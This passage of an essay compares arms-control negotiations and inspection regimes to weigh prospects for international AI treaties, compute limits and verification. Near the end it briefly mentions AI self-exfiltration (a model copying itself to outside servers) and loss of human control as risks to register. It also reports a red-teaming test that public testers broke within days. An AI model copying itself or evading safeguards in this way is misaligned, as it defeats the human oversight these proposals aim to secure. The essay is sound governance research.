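| Autonomous weapons | Mostly diplomats and lawyers | A description of the weapons | Medium | Hardly | High | Consensus | – | No treaty so far |
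| Council of Europe convention | Officials, academics and others | Dangers to rights, and the need for a treaty | Broad, without defence | Partly, through national reports | Low | Council's ministers adopt | 3 | Not in force |
| US–China expert dialogue | Strategists and lawyers | Which terms to define | Broad | No | Low | Both governments | 2, link doubtful | No |
| Scientific panels on AI | Mostly scientists | AI is outpacing efforts to measure it | Broad | Nothing to check | None | No negotiation | – | No |

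Of the columns, how much the leading powers had to give up best separates the cases that led to treaties from those that did not, though not perfectly. They gave up little in the partial test ban, the Montreal Protocol, the laser ban and the Council of Europe's convention. They would have given up something they valued in 1946, in cyberspace and on autonomous weapons, and none of these produced a treaty. Climate largely fits the pattern, because governments left binding emissions cuts out of the 1992 convention and later made the cuts voluntary. The comprehensive test ban is a partial exception. States adopted it even though it required the nuclear powers to give something up, but several of those powers have kept it from entering into force. Some cases produced no treaty even though little was asked of the leading powers, as in the dialogue between the United States and China, where neither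 government was seeking one.

All four narrow questions led to a treaty text, but only two of the six broad ones did. However, negotiators often narrowed the question to make agreement easier, for instance by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty and binoculars out of the laser ban. Narrowness may therefore be as much a result of successful bargaining as a cause of it. The decision rule explains less, because states agreed on the laser ban under the same consensus rule that kept them from agreeing on a mandate on autonomous weapons. States also did not always need a way to check compliance, since nobody inspects arsenals for blinding lasers.

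### Agreement without a treaty, and treaties without agreed terms

Expert agreement is not sufficient for a treaty. Scientists agreed unanimously in 1946 and no treaty followed, and the cyber norms and the 2026 description of autonomous weapons point the same way. The experts in these cases may not have agreed on the right things, but that explanation makes it almost impossible to test whether agreement is sufficient, because after any failure one can find something the experts had left open.

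States also do not need agreed definitions before they can bind themselves. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in outer space. It does not define where outer space begins, and states still have not agreed on a boundary.

The gap did little harm because the main prohibition did not depend on where space begins. A satellite carrying a bomb would be in space by anyone's definition. A long-range missile climbs far above the atmosphere but comes down without going into orbit, so the treaty allows it wherever the boundary lies. The superpowers cared more about whether they could detect a violation. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) found that American officials thought their intelligence services could tell an armed satellite from a harmless one. A 1966 American report concluded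 that a Soviet programme to put bombs in orbit would be "extremely difficult to conceal".

Later talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, and in these talks the definition of a weapon did matter. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, while the Americans insisted that it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove it. A clearer definition would not have solved this, because the same spacecraft could be used for both repair and sabotage.

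Other treaties also left important matters open. Governments signed the 1985 ozone convention before they agreed on how serious the danger was, and the Council of Europe's convention never defines "risk". These cases are still consistent with a weaker claim, that the parties need to agree roughly on what they are restricting. This is close to Haas's "some consensus", but it is nearly trivial because any treaty must have a subject.

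### The trade-off between inspection and secrecy

Checking seems to matter most when a state has something to gain from cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to let inspectors look wherever they like because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see how to win a war. This would help explain why rivals continue expensive arms races when they should usually do better by agreeing to stop. The standard explanation is fear of secret cheating, but that leaves open why states do not remove the fear by allowing unrestricted inspections.

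Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. In the simplest kind of deal, the second state relies on its own spies and satellites. If we leave out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps the deal when:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects the work. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is what the cheater gains from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose when the deal collapses, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

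Suppose that *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 20, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. The expected gain from cheating is (0.2 × 50) − 1, or 9. The expected loss is 20 × (0.2 + 0.8*τ*), or 4 + 16*τ*, so the deal holds only if *τ*, the chance of detection, is at least 31 per cent. If satellites provide only a 10 per cent chance, the watching state needs inspectors. But if raising the chance to 31 per cent would also show the inspectors where to strike, the watching state may do better by attacking than by keeping its promises. The other state will foresee this and refuse to let them in, so no level of inspection works for both sides.

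Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three episodes that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s although, on their account, it was not protecting a weapons programme. The office that had concealed its weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.
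- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.
- In the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could observe from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, but only after negotiators had found less revealing methods. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

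The theory fits several cases in the table. The 1963 treaty covered tests that each side could mostly detect from outside, and Soviet officials rejected inspections as a cover for espionage. The laser ban did not need inspections because few armies had much to gain from cheating. The Soviet case is not independent support, however, since Coe and Vaynman drew on the Cold War for evidence. The theory also explains little about states that refuse a limit because they want to use the weapon, which seems to be Russia's position on autonomous weapons.

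Coe and Vaynman do not discuss expert advice, but their model suggests how it could help. If experts convinced both governments that an arms race was more dangerous than they had thought, *S* would rise. With *S* at 40 instead of 20 and everything else unchanged, the deal would hold with a detection rate of only about 3 per cent. The governments would then share an understanding of how large the danger is, which a list of definitions does not provide.

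### AI models and computing hardware

Vaynman and Volpe extended the argument to 24 weapon technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed over time. They asked how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which affects how much inspectors need to see. They also asked how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

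| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970; few obstacles | 16 episodes, including warships; states limit or avoid inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | 6 episodes, including nuclear technology; states need close inspections but can often accept them | 5 episodes, including drones and cyber weapons; only one agreement, on biological weapons |

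AI was not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to belong with drones and cyber weapons. A military model may look the same as a civilian one, and examining its inner workings could reveal secrets about many weapons and products. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". That forecast is too strong for a technology outside their data. They also coded the cases themselves, after the outcomes were known, and their theory deliberately sets politics aside.

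Still, AI models are hard to inspect. An inspector who gets full access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, might be able to copy it. Even honest inspectors may not know what to look for. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. For example, two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Researchers have no equivalent test that experts everywhere would accept as showing that an AI model is dangerous.

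Computing hardware is easier to watch because large training runs need many specialised chips from a few suppliers. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues described several ways to track the hardware, including sales reports, customs data, satellite and infrared images of data centres, and electricity records. Chips might also carry identifiers that reveal their location, but this needed more research.

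A count of chips does not show what they are being used for. Suppose a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the limit in about 29 days. Satellite images could show the building and its heat, but not whether the chips were used to train one model over the limit or several under it. An inspector who read the computer logs could find out, but might also learn how the company trains its models.

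A device that reported only whether a run had exceeded the limit would be equivalent to the missile-factory sensor. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. Coe and Vaynman also suggest neutral inspectors, though the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust them.

### A check on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was not among the cases used to identify the pattern, so it offers a modest test of it. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspections. After joining, the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, and the outside world learned of its extent from defectors. In 1991 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to study, from a scientific and technical standpoint, possible ways of verifying the ban.

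The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, ranging from monitoring scientific publications to satellite surveillance, interviews, laboratory samples and permanent monitors in factories. For each measure, they considered whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would endanger commercial secrets. They also looked at five combinations of measures.

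The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), adopted by consensus, concluded that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was complying. It found that some combinations of measures could provide useful information, but it did not recommend a system. The experts also heard encouraging results from two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical plant. In both, the countries reported that giving inspectors access had not compromised commercial secrets.

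Given this pattern, we would expect trouble here. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons, and the industry is large and secretive. The United States had much to protect in both its companies and its biological defence research.

A majority of the parties asked for a conference to consider the report, according to the United Nations, and a different group began negotiating a protocol in 1995. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) wrongly attributes the protocol to the earlier experts. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it could not support the text "even with changes", the Arms Control Association reported.

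The American negotiator's reasons match the trade-off closely. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, said that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Making the inspections strong enough to catch cheating would have increased those risks. The Bush administration may have had other reasons, and the talks might have failed anyway because some other governments were also holding out.

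The 1972 convention fits the pattern less neatly, because states accepted a ban that was hard to verify and that they could gain from violating. The best explanation is probably that they were giving up little, at least in the case of the United States, which had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union valued the weapons more and violated the ban.

### What comparative research adds

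Wasil and colleagues looked for lessons for AI in five arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START nuclear treaties, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the voluntary Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. They described each one's purpose, powers and governance, and a case of non-compliance. They concluded that verification is essential, that agreements must balance openness against secrecy, and that benefits such as access to peaceful technology encourage states to join.

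Negotiators succeeded in creating all five arrangements, so the study cannot show why other negotiations fail. Its cases also complicate the lesson about verification. An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors did establish that Syria was not complying with the chemical weapons ban, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect it. Verification can reveal cheating, but the parties still have to agree on how to respond.

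Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) asked whether treaties work once states have them. They searched about 24,000 records, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, found 224 relevant studies, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed likely to make the other treaties more effective.

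This is an average, and some treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, do succeed. But it is a reason not to treat a signed AI treaty as a success in itself. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, imposes no penalties.

Other work suggests that politics can matter as much as the technology. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that leadership changes and social unrest can create openings for arms control. Gorbachev's rise is consistent with this, since it made Soviet monitoring policy more open. A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. The table has no column for timing, but timing may explain why a proposal that failed under one leader succeeded under the next.

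### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table has only eleven rows, so several different explanations could fit it equally well. Even if each of the five main explanations (the experts' agreement, the breadth of the question, checking, cost and the decision rule) could only be high or low, there would be 32 possible combinations, most of which never occur in the table. The rows are also not independent, because the United States and Russia appear in most of them and negotiators copied earlier treaties.

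The choice of cases is another weakness, because well-known successes are easier to find than forgotten talks. The ratings for cost and breadth are also judgements made with the outcome already known. Every case in the table includes some expert agreement, so the table cannot show whether treaties are more likely with expert agreement than without it. Testing that would require comparable cases in which experts disagreed or nobody consulted them.

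Governments often bring experts together because they already want a deal. Soviet officials in 1958 thought the experts were only preparing the formalities of a treaty. The Council of Europe's member governments had asked for a study of a possible treaty before its committee recommended one. In such cases, the desire for a deal may explain both the experts' work and the treaty. The meetings on laser weapons are better evidence of influence, because the Red Cross called them when most governments regarded the weapon as science fiction. Seismologists also began their work in 1976 with no treaty in sight, and although they did not create the political opening of the 1990s, they had a network ready when it came.

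### Treaty proposals that depend on expert consensus

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 give experts a larger role than they had in most of these cases. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" covering civilian and military models. Models trained with computing power above a threshold would need audits. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise that threshold. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause its development.

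The treaty would not need a complete definition of dangerous AI, because the institutes could update the rules as the science changed. The Montreal Protocol benefited from a similar arrangement. But a pause could cost the United States and China far more than a ban on CFCs did, and the proposal needs both countries. Its audits would also require access to the models' inner workings. To protect secrets, each country's institute could test the models developed there, and the others could accept its results. This would reduce the risk of espionage, but rivals would have to trust each other's inspectors.

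The institutes would also need better tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that evaluations could not certify a model as safe. Even after experts agree on how to test a model, they might disagree for a long time about what the results mean.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a limit on computing power should end. Finke surveyed nuclear, biological and environmental treaties, among others, and found none that set out conditions under which the whole agreement would have achieved its purpose and could stop. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh the dangers differently, with one worrying most about unemployment and another about rogue AI. They might also be more or less cautious than the council, and would then see its decision as a loss of sovereignty.

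Experts could instead answer a narrower question, such as whether a system had resisted every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a test in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system, and none obtained harmful answers on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Meeting a clear, agreed condition can therefore give false reassurance.

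Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A state could withdraw after four months' notice. The plan would let states begin before experts agree, much as the 1985 ozone convention did, but with limits that apply from the start. The deadline is its weak point, because if an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume development only has to reject the proposed conditions and wait for the limit to expire.

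The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in July 2026 that relies more directly on shared definitions. The ICT4Peace Foundation helped to launch it. Governments would agree on definitions of four dangers: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control. They would also adopt minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. The group's president suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations for high-risk models, and a register of dangerous incidents.

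The pattern suggests that agreeing on a register would be much easier than agreeing on a common definition of manipulation. A register needs few resources and could start with a short list of events, such as a model copying itself to outside servers. A common definition of manipulation would be harder because it would revive the dispute over information security that has divided Russia and China from Western governments for years. The register should probably not wait for all four definitions.

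Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. A ban on using AI to attack hospitals, for instance, would not require inspecting models. It would be narrow, and most governments would lose little by accepting it. But other states could respond only after an attack, and they might not know who was responsible. The approach is least useful for irreversible loss of control, because by the time anyone observed a violation it could be too late to respond.
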